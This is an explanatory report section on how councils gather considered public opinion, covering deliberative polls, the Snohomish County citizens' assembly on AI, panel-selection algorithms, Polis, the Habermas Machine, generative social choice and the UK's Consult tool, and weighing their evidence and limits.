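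The models could not reproduce project descriptions from Toulouse and Wrocław when prompted with titles or opening lines, so they probably weren't just recalling old results.

A ranking of this quality still can't safely produce a short list. Toulouse funded 72 of its 183 projects in 2024, and Zambrano and colleagues report that a list would have needed between 140 and 164 projects to include every winner. The real number may be higher, because their figure for a random order, about 132, seems too low. A random order would almost always place at least one winner among the last few projects, so the list would need to include nearly all 183.

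The researchers also had to use projects that the cities had already shortlisted, because the full lists of proposals weren't available. Nobody knows how well the models would handle the vague, duplicate or unworkable ideas that committees normally remove.

Predictions from past votes favour proposals that resemble earlier winners. The kind of project the city has already built would score well, while a new kind might have nothing similar in the records. Zambrano and colleagues therefore suggest using the predictions as one factor in an initial ranking that people review. If staff used that ranking only to decide which proposals to check first, a bad prediction would delay the city's answer to a resident, but her proposal could still reach the ballot.

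## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, and attempts to simulate them

A budget vote records what residents want when they fill in the ballot, however little they know about the projects. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people information and time to debate it before asking what they want. Their results measure considered preferences as well as anything does, so any prediction of those preferences has to match those results.

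A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A council that holds a deliberative poll gets ratings of proposals someone has already written, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly write and vote on their own proposals, which may include ideas no official had thought of.

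### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the research organisation NORC recruited the voters from a panel it maintains to represent the country. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing with arguments for and against each option, which an advisory committee of people with different views had checked for balance.

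From Thursday to Sunday, the voters alternated between small groups and plenary sessions of 90 minutes each. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13, each with a moderator, and they stayed in the same group throughout. In the plenaries, they questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before going home, they rated the proposals again.

A control group of 844 voters answered almost the same questionnaires without attending. If that week's news had made everybody more favourable towards immigration, the control group's answers would have changed too, and the researchers could have allowed for it.

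### Snohomish County asks about AI

Snohomish County, near Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to hold a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026.

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent home. A program called Panel then drew a random group from those who replied, matching the county's population, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Each received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers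 provided childcare.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the three weekends. On the first, members questioned academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and read a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. On the second, they acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim trying to get help from an automated operator. Then they wrote proposals and commented on each other's. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be 5%.

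On the third weekend, the members edited the proposals and voted anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80% to pass, and 35 did. The one unanimous proposal was that the county use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. The members also wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the systems.

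With 29 voters, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach 80%. A proposal that AI should help employees and not replace whole departments or job classes got 79%, which is 23 votes if everyone voted, so it would have passed with one more supporter.

The 80% threshold has a statistical advantage. If the 29 were a simple random sample, an 80% vote would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so it would be good evidence that most residents would agree after the same three weekends. A 60% vote could easily occur by chance even if most residents would not agree. But the threshold also excludes proposals that divide people, and those may be the ones on which a council most needs advice. A deliberative poll would have reported the split on replacing staff whether or not people agreed. Snohomish's organisers partly solved this by including proposals that got between 50% and 80% of the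 vote in the final report, where they were listed as having "broad support".

### Fair to the people who volunteered

Assembly organisers usually set quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Many panels may satisfy all the quotas, and how software picks among them affects each volunteer's chance of a seat.

Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and also one renter and one owner. Eight people volunteer: three women who rent, three men who own, one man who rents and one woman who owns. There are ten valid pairs. Nine combine a woman who rents with a man who owns, and the tenth is the man who rents and the woman who owns. If software picks a valid pair at random, the two people in the tenth pair each have a 10% chance of a seat, and the other six each have a 30% chance.

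LEXIMIN, an algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. In this example, it picks the unusual pair a quarter of the time and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine pairs, so all eight people have a 25% chance. Equal chances are not always possible. If only one renter had volunteered, that person would be certain of a seat.

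LEXIMIN evens out the chances of selection only among volunteers. People who ignore the invitation have no chance, and they may think differently from those who reply. Suppose half of a county worries about AI, and 5% of the worried people reply but only 2% of the others. Then 71% of the volunteers are worried. Quotas for age, gender and district will leave that figure about the same unless worry varies a lot between those groups.

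Many of the Snohomish members arrived with strong views. One joined because she was "very against AI", and another was a software engineer who used it every day. Payment and childcare help attract people who would never attend a council meeting, but they don't make anyone interested in the subject. Dropouts cause a further problem, because the organisers balanced a group of 40 but the county heard from only 29 of them.

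### Who feels like a representative

Demographic quotas work best if people feel represented by someone of their own age or region, or if the quotas also produce the right mix of opinions. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in the United Kingdom.

They used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles whose traits vary at random, so researchers can isolate the effect of each trait. Respondents saw two invented assembly members at a time and picked the one who would represent them better. Every profile listed gender, age group, ethnicity, education, disability status, region and type of area. Depending on the task, it also listed the member's party, level of concern about climate change, or both. Each trait had a 50% chance of matching the respondent's own.

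The first survey had 1,151 respondents, who each made five choices for a general assembly and five for a climate assembly. The second had 576 respondents, who each made ten choices for a climate assembly.

| | General assembly, party shown | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 5,755 | 5,755 | 5,760 |
| Trait that mattered most | Party | Climate concern | Party, then climate concern |
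| Choices predicted by counting matching traits | 66.6% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Choices predicted by weighting the traits | 72.5% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Choices predicted by a model whose weights vary with the respondent | 73.8% | 77.7% | 71.0% |

Age and region were generally the most important traits after the political ones, while disability status and type of area mattered less. Age seemed most important to the youngest respondents. In the general task, those aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group. Women also penalised candidates of another gender more than men did, by 12 points compared with five. The researchers treat these differences between groups as exploratory.

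The models in the table predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, where guessing would get 50% right. The most flexible model was between one and two and a half percentage points more accurate than the weighted model, but it used more than 200 parameters rather than eight or nine. It still got more than a fifth of the choices wrong. The profiles also left out some of what people look for. When the second survey asked what else would help, the most common suggestion, from 27 people, was qualities such as listening and openness.

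Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether quotas on some traits would balance a trait the organisers had left out. For each set of quotas, they used LEXIMIN to draw 250 panels of 40 from the 1,151 respondents, and compared the panels' climate concern with that of all the respondents. Their error measure is the share of a panel's members whose level of concern would have to change for the panel to match all the respondents. Multiplying this share by 40 gives the number of seats.

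| Quotas | Average seats out of place, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Only a quota on climate concern made much difference. Demographic quotas did no better than random selection, and adding party to them hardly helped, although party and climate concern were moderately associated.

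For an assembly on climate change, organisers should therefore ask volunteers about their concern and set a quota for it. The quota should come from a survey of the public. In the experiment, the target was the pool's own mix, so the test measured only the luck of the draw. If worried people are more likely to volunteer, a quota that copies the volunteers will preserve the imbalance. (The experiment can't show how large that imbalance would be, since its pool was people who take online surveys.)

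The result also matters for models that infer views from demographics. If balancing a panel on seven demographic traits balances its climate concern no better than chance, a model that knows only those traits has little evidence about which residents are concerned. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that demographic personas were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Modellers and assembly organisers can both do better by asking people one question about the subject.

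### What changed, and for how long

On 26 of the 47 proposals in Dallas, large numbers of Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues report some shifts of 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's views hardly changed.

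Typical changes are much smaller. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalysed questions from several American deliberative polls and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on the scale from 0 to 10.

Ten months later, participants in Dallas had moved much of the way back towards their original views, and the remaining difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a council wants advice. But a council that builds a bus lane a year after the panel meets can't assume that even the panel's members will still support it.

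Effects on political involvement lasted longer. According to PolicyEd, a website of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a year later participants who had known or cared little about politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They were also more likely to vote and to think their views were worth hearing.

Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. The raw gap doesn't measure the weekend's effect, because people willing to spend four days in Dallas may already have differed from those who only filled in questionnaires.

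Deliberative polls have since covered rules for decision-making software. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Another 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado served as controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. With 52 participants, a result near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the Colorado sample can reveal only large shifts in opinion.

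### Reasons, framing or company

The control group shows that attending the weekend changed people's answers, but not which part of the weekend changed them, because participants were exposed to the briefing, the experts, the moderator and a dozen new acquaintances together.

Supporters of deliberative polls think that participants mostly respond to reasons. They point out that participants learn facts about the issues and that opinion doesn't always move in the same political direction. In Dallas, participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four subjects, which would be odd if the organisers had been pushing one party's programme.

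That doesn't rule out a slant within a subject. A briefing can give two pages to each side of every proposal and still omit the option that most people would have liked. In Snohomish, one member complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to include as an appendix. Several members also asked why no county employee had spoken to them. The county said it had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, but members therefore wrote rules for county employees without hearing from any.

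Group pressure is another possibility. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, note that people who know others are watching may go along with the dominant view. Private questionnaires reduce this risk but don't remove it, since someone who has spent a weekend with the same dozen people may want to agree with them even when nobody will see her answers. Researchers can check for conformity by assigning people to groups at random. If people conform, groups that start with a majority for a bus lane should become more supportive of it, and groups that start with a majority against it should become more opposed. If people respond to the same good reasons, both kinds of group should move in the same direction.

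Hewitt and colleagues' main experiment gives some evidence on this, although they designed it to study chatbots' influence. They asked 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six language models, for about ten minutes on average. Three quarters discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy chats tended to go the same way as those in the polls. The travel chats had no such effect.

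These people talked to a chatbot alone, so group pressure can't explain why their views moved as the deliberators' had. Information and arguments are a more likely cause. But the chats did not bring the parties together, as the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened by a statistically insignificant 0.03 points. Convergence may therefore depend on meeting people from the other side, though the experiment doesn't show whether people who meet understand each other better or are just being agreeable. The comparison is also rough, because a ten-minute chat is much shorter than a weekend and the models may have been biased. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar shifts can have different causes.

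### What a government pays for and what it does with the result

Paying 29 people $500 each costs $14,500, which is probably a small part of an assembly's budget. The budget also has to cover letters, a venue, childcare and facilitators. In Snohomish, five foundations paid most of the cost. A council that wanted an assembly on every contested bus lane would have to pay for each one itself, and each time find dozens of residents with three free weekends.

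One way to save money is to automate the moderator while keeping human participants. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin considers whether technology could bring organised deliberation to far more people.

Governments sometimes act on assemblies' recommendations by putting them to the whole electorate in a referendum. Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, after panels made up mostly or entirely of randomly selected citizens recommended both changes. In British Columbia, almost 58% of voters in a 2005 referendum backed the new voting system that an assembly had proposed the year before, but the government had required 60%.

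Snohomish County's council kept the final decision on its civic assembly's AI proposals. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why, after public hearings. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised their work, but that recognition doesn't commit it to any of the 35 proposals. An explanation for each rejected proposal would at least let members see whether the council had a reason.

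### Predicting a change of mind

To predict what a resident would think after deliberating, a model has to estimate what she thinks now and how discussion would change it. An error in either estimate makes the prediction wrong.

A council can avoid part of the problem by measuring current opinion directly. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of residents favour the bus lane, and support among participants in a deliberative poll rises from 48% to 57%. Adding that nine-point shift to the survey result gives an estimate that 54% of residents would favour the lane after deliberation. This estimate assumes that residents who did not take part would have changed their minds as much as the participants did.

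The shift is also hard to measure with a small panel. If a quarter of the participants switch sides, in either direction, the standard error of the shift is roughly √(0.25/n) for n participants. That is about eight percentage points for 40 people and just over two for 500. A citizens' assembly is therefore too small to support this calculation, but a large deliberative poll could support it.

A model might predict the shift without a panel. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of change has some regularity, which is encouraging. But their participants were real people whose views changed in real conversations, so the study doesn't show that a model can predict people's views or how they would change. A council that used chats like these to estimate considered opinion would also probably overestimate how far apart the parties would be after meeting.

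### Panels with nobody in them

Simulated deliberation replaces the participants with software agents. Novelli and colleagues propose simulating a city panel this way, and call the result a digital twin of the whole group. The modeller first gives each agent an age, income and education, using the city's overall figures if there is no data about individual participants. Records from social media and online consultation platforms supply political opinions and habits, such as how often people post or only read. Rules determine whom each agent talks to and when it changes its view. A language model can also let the agents remember earlier exchanges, look up information and argue in ordinary words.

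The rule for how simulated agents change their views can decide the result in advance. Suppose three agents rate the bus lane 2, 4 and 9 out of 10, and in each round every agent moves halfway to the group's average, which is 5. After one round they are at 3.5, 4.5 and 7, and after several they are all close to 5. Under this rule, agents will converge on any subject and their average support will never change, whereas average opinion in Dallas did move.

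Language-model agents don't need such a formula, but how easily they change position depends on how developers trained the model. If one model plays every member of the panel, the same argument may sway them all. Adding more agents would not fix that, just as adding synthetic respondents does not fix a bias they share.

Novelli and colleagues want to use simulations to test the rules of a deliberative process, and say they don't aim to replace real participants. Real deliberations are expensive, and organisers can't rerun one with shorter sessions to see what would have happened.

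Some of these tests need no predictions of opinion. The Snohomish panel lost 11 of its 40 members before the final vote. Its organisers could have simulated thousands of panels, removed members at the rates seen elsewhere, and counted how often the remaining members still matched the county. They might then have chosen 55 people or lined up substitutes. Kalayci and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with 250 panels for each set of quotas, and found a weakness in demographic quotas.

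Testing discussion rules is harder, because a simulation can show whether four short sessions work better than two long ones only if its agents roughly imitate how people tire, lose interest and interrupt each other. A mistake here would do limited harm, since real people will still attend the assembly and the organisers will notice if the format fails.

If a council replaces participants with simulated agents, it relies on the simulation being right about what residents would conclude, and no participants are there to notice errors. The simulation also draws on sources with known faults. Consultation platforms attract people who are already engaged, as Novelli and colleagues acknowledge, and demographics are a poor guide to many opinions. An agent might well raise the environmental impact of data centres, as the Snohomish members did, but the council could not tell whether any resident cared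 enough to write an appendix about it in her free time.

Novelli and colleagues suggest checking a model before use by simulating a past event and comparing the result with what happened. Their paper is a proposal and reports no such comparison. Past events are also a weak test for language models, whose training data may include the outcome.

A stronger test would run alongside a new deliberative poll. Researchers would give the agents the participants' first questionnaires and the same briefing, and record the agents' final answers before the real participants met. They would then compare these answers with the participants' second questionnaires. To pass, the simulation should beat the prediction that nobody changes their mind, which will be nearly right on any question where opinion barely moves. It should also predict the direction of change correctly on questions where opinion moves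 a lot, and for people who started on different sides. The test would add little to the cost of a poll that was already taking place.

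## AI that interviews people and condenses what they say

A council that asks residents directly what they want can still act on an inference. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer collected about 6,500 words from each person. Interviewing 1,000 residents that way would produce about 6.5 million words, more than any official will read, so a program has to shorten them. Every way of shortening them involves guessing what people meant or how they would have answered a question they never saw.

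### Polis and the votes nobody cast

Polis, an open-source consultation platform, avoids much of the interpretation by having people vote on short statements. The organiser writes the first ones. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports a median of 23 across the 119 conversations it analyses. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. If the organiser allows it, they can also write their own statements, of up to 140 characters each, for others to vote on.

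The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are usually empty. In conversations where participants kept adding statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available to them. The share of empty cells grows with the number of statements. In examples from *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), 20 votes cover 65% of a conversation with 31 statements, but only about 1% of one with 1,719.

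Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If 30 people agree with a statement and 10 disagree, the average is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, so everyone who hasn't voted on it is counted as halfway between neutral and agreeing. Grossi notes the democratic objection that this assigns people attitudes they never expressed.

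The software uses the completed matrix to sort people into groups. It uses a method called principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants' votes differ most, and plots each person as a point. It then divides the points into two to five groups, so that people who voted alike mostly end up together.

Polis also scores statements for what its developers call group-informed consensus. A statement does well only if people both inside and outside any given group are likely to approve of it, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). For each group, the software estimates the chance of agreement as

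(A + 1) / (S + 2)

where A is the number of members who agreed and S the number who responded, including those who passed. It then multiplies the groups' figures together. Suppose 96 residents vote on two statements about the bus lane, and Polis has found a group of 78 and a group of 18:

| Statement | Agree in group 1 (of 78) | Agree in group 2 (of 18) | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
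| "Build the bus lane" | 75 | 3 | 81% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| "Keep the parking bay outside the clinic" | 55 | 15 | 73% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |

The lane has more supporters, but the parking bay scores far higher because both groups want it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of supporters in the least supportive group, which also ranks the bay (71%) above the lane (17%).

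The score can mislead when a group has hardly seen a statement. If nobody in group 2 had voted on the lane, the formula would put the group's chance of agreement at 1/2, and the lane would score 0.48 instead of 0.19.

How the software groups people matters even more. If it had divided the same 96 people into two groups of 48, with the supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, the lane would have scored 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and the parking bay 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52. The order would have reversed with the same votes.

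Polis's grouping is hard to check. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the last, so the result depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the data that Polis exports. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't argue that his figures are better. Still, an official who reports that residents form two groups should know that the same votes might have produced four.

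The platform and the organiser also influence which statements people vote on. Polis is designed to give a statement with ten agreements 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one with ten disagreements, so people see unpopular statements less often. A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although the rate was much lower in a typical conversation.

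In the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen asked 33,547 participants in 2018 what it should stand for. The median conversation had 332 participants. Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis in a consultation on how to regulate Uber. In Austria, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations in 2022. The results went to a national climate assembly that was meeting at the time, so its members could discuss them before officials received any recommendations.

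### The Habermas Machine

Statements of 140 characters leave little room for reasons. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system of language models named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, takes whole paragraphs as input and writes a statement intended to win a group's endorsement.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that condenses people's written views into a group statement. The participants were in small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. Each person privately wrote up to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then drafted many candidate statements for the group, and a second model used each person's text to predict how that person would rank them. The system ran an election with these predicted rankings, using a voting rule that keeps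 near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

Nobody had voted up to this point. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The models used the critiques to draft new statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, the participants chose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

The system is most likely to misrepresent a participant when it predicts how they would rank the drafts. In a group of five, misreading one person can reverse a 3–2 preference between two drafts, and participants can't vote for a draft they never see. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the model may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write non-standard English.

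The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals and could not revise their statements after hearing critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

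Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a 3–2 split counts as 20 percentage points and a 4–1 split as 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in 75 other groups where people only read and rated each other's opinions, so seeing other views was not enough to bring people together.

An analysis of the text suggests that minorities kept their influence on the wording. They made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Support for the majority position grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority position.

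The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, so they tested only part of what a citizens' assembly does.

Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. Volpe objects to the goal of seeking agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument: Habermas never said that discussion should be organised to produce consensus, and a system that searches for agreement may get in the way of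 people speaking for themselves.

A later experiment with a different kind of AI mediator partly supports the worry about trust. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people in groups of three divide real donations among charities in a text chat, in most cases with a language model as facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The experiment shows that people's satisfaction with an AI mediator is poor evidence that the mediator is neutral, though it did not test the Habermas Machine, which never puts participants in a chat together.

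A council may also learn less than it needs from an endorsed statement. Nearly everyone might accept "residents want faster buses and good access to the clinic", but their agreement wouldn't settle whether to build the lane. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

According to the 2026 paper, bland statements become more likely as groups grow. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, then combining the statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if one person at each table worries about the clinic and every table's statement leaves that out, the next round starts with no mention of a worry shared by 100 people.

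### Five statements for a whole city

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) deals with this problem by producing several statements instead of looking for one that suits everybody. It describes a process that reduces a large body of written opinions to a short list of statements, or slate, that represents the writers' views in proportion to how many people hold them.

Suppose 100 residents write about the bus lane and the council wants five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. A language model looks for a statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate as highly as possible. A model then predicts how much each resident would like that statement, and the algorithm sets aside the 20 predicted to like it most. It repeats this with the remaining 80 residents, then 60, until it has five statements and nobody is left.

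Suppose 60 residents want the lane, 25 oppose it because of parking, and 15 would rather spend the money on a playground. Choosing the five most popular statements might give five versions of "build the lane". The slate should include at least one statement that represents the 25 who oppose the lane, because they are more than a fifth of the residents.

Fish and colleagues prove a precise version of this, called balanced justified representation. The process matches each resident to one statement on the slate, dividing residents as evenly as possible among the statements. It guarantees that no 20 residents could all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their own matched statements below it.

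The guarantee requires only one of the 20 to be satisfied with her statement. It does not cover the 15 who want a playground, because they are fewer than 20. Asking for seven statements would lower the threshold to 15 people, so whoever sets the number of statements also decides how small a minority the guarantee covers.

The proof also assumes that the models predict every rating correctly and find the best possible statement each time. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), calculates how much the guarantee weakens when they don't. If no predicted rating is off by more than β, and the writing model's statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ. The β counts twice because the model may overrate a resident's own statement and underrate the alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, if β and δ were both one point, the guarantee would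 weaken by three points, which leaves little of it. The limit β has to hold for every prediction, so a low average error is not enough.

The follow-up also lets statements count by different amounts toward a total limit. If the limit is on length, for example, a group can have one long statement or several short ones.

Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample of participants felt better represented by a social-choice algorithm's summary than by one from Polis. This supports the general approach, but people can feel represented by a slate even if the guarantee behind it fails.

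### Sorting fifty thousand responses

Governments more often use AI for the simpler task of counting how many people raised each point in a consultation. The British government's tool, Consult, first reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of common themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and officials can correct the assignments.

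Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,000 responses. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes that the tool found with the share of its chosen themes that were correct:

F1 = 2 / (1/share found + 1/share correct)

If a reviewer thinks an answer contains themes A and C but Consult assigns only A, Consult has found half the themes and assigned no wrong ones. Its score is 2/(1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.67.

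The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of answers unchanged. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and fully agreed on 62% of answers. Consult therefore seems to agree with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. But the Scottish reviewers saw the tool's themes before deciding and took a median of 23 seconds per answer, so they may have accepted some themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

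Makinson and colleagues conclude that the tool's errors had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. But on their example question, the two most common themes changed places. Consult found theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277, while the reviewers found A in 250 and B in 329, so an official relying on the uncorrected count would have given ministers the wrong top concern.

Consult did worse with unusual answers. Reviewers used the label "Other", for reasons not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where a person saw one. Part of the gap arose because reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative answers or when they overlooked an existing theme. They later found that Consult's first, longer list had included most of the missing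 themes, which suggests that officials should be slower to shorten it.

Such losses barely change the F1 score. If ten of 2,000 people mention the clinic and the tool misses it every time, the average score falls by at most 0.005. Checking a sample of answers may also miss them. If one answer in 200 raises a concern, there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 won't include it.

Ordinary summaries have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models' summaries of 3,000 opinions on ten questions and found that they systematically under-represented minority positions. Another model, trained on 3,600 people's judgements of summaries, did the scoring. Its scores correlated with people's own at only about 0.48, so the study is better evidence of a general tendency than of which summariser is best. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary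 Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a group out from misstating its position. A resident who reads the summary can spot a misstatement, but an official who reads nothing else can't tell that a group is missing.

Consult's largest reported test came in 2025, when the Independent Water Commission asked for views on regulating water companies in England and Wales. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or under two seconds per response, so they can have read only a fraction of the responses.

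Two groups of experts also coded responses for comparison. Consult's F1 scores against them were 0.79 and 0.82, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These two percentages are not comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult's are still higher.

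The 50,114 responses are weak evidence about the public as a whole, because 48,345 of them (96%) came through campaigns by four organisations and only 1,605 through the official website (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The commission analysed some campaign answers separately because the questions differed, and noted where campaigns had greatly increased the numbers. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from bodies such as water companies, regulators and charities, but most members of the public had no assurance that a person would read theirs.

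Sorting the free-text answers revealed a preference that the commission's multiple-choice question had missed. When asked what they most wanted from the water system, 17% of respondents chose "other", and the most common theme in their explanations was nationalisation.

The commission used the responses to inform its recommendations, and the government decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The government credits Consult with speeding up that decision, but this does not show that the responses changed it. The UK government said in 2025 that the Scottish consultation was due to inform a bill on cosmetic procedures.

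To choose an AI tool, officials have to decide what they need to know, because better accuracy scores won't settle the choice. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Turobov and Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through four kinds of AI analysis and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. A council worried about small groups may find a separate summary for each group more useful than one overall count. AskThePublic, a chatbot described in the University of Lausanne's *Could AI help policymakers hear citizens better?*, can summarise feedback on proposed European Union laws by type of stakeholder.

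### Asking again when answers conflict

Even a careful reader can't always tell what someone wants. Suppose a resident votes against a bus lane and explains that buses should be faster. A program will count her as an opponent if it relies on her vote, but may count her as a supporter if it relies on her explanation.

In *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) estimated which values mattered most to each person in a large survey on the energy transition, using the choices people made and the reasons they gave. When the two conflicted, the researchers gave priority to the reasons, which improved the estimates. Their method rests on the philosophical assumption that people's values show in how they justify a choice, but some people may give the reason that sounds most respectable.

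Liscio and colleagues therefore propose that the program ask the participant about the conflict instead of settling it by a rule. Their method for choosing which participants to question first did not do substantially better than similar, simpler methods. Their results are stronger evidence for paying attention to conflicts than for any particular way of following them up.

The resident might reply that she would welcome faster buses if the parking bay outside the clinic stayed, an answer that no rule for weighing her vote against her explanation could have produced.

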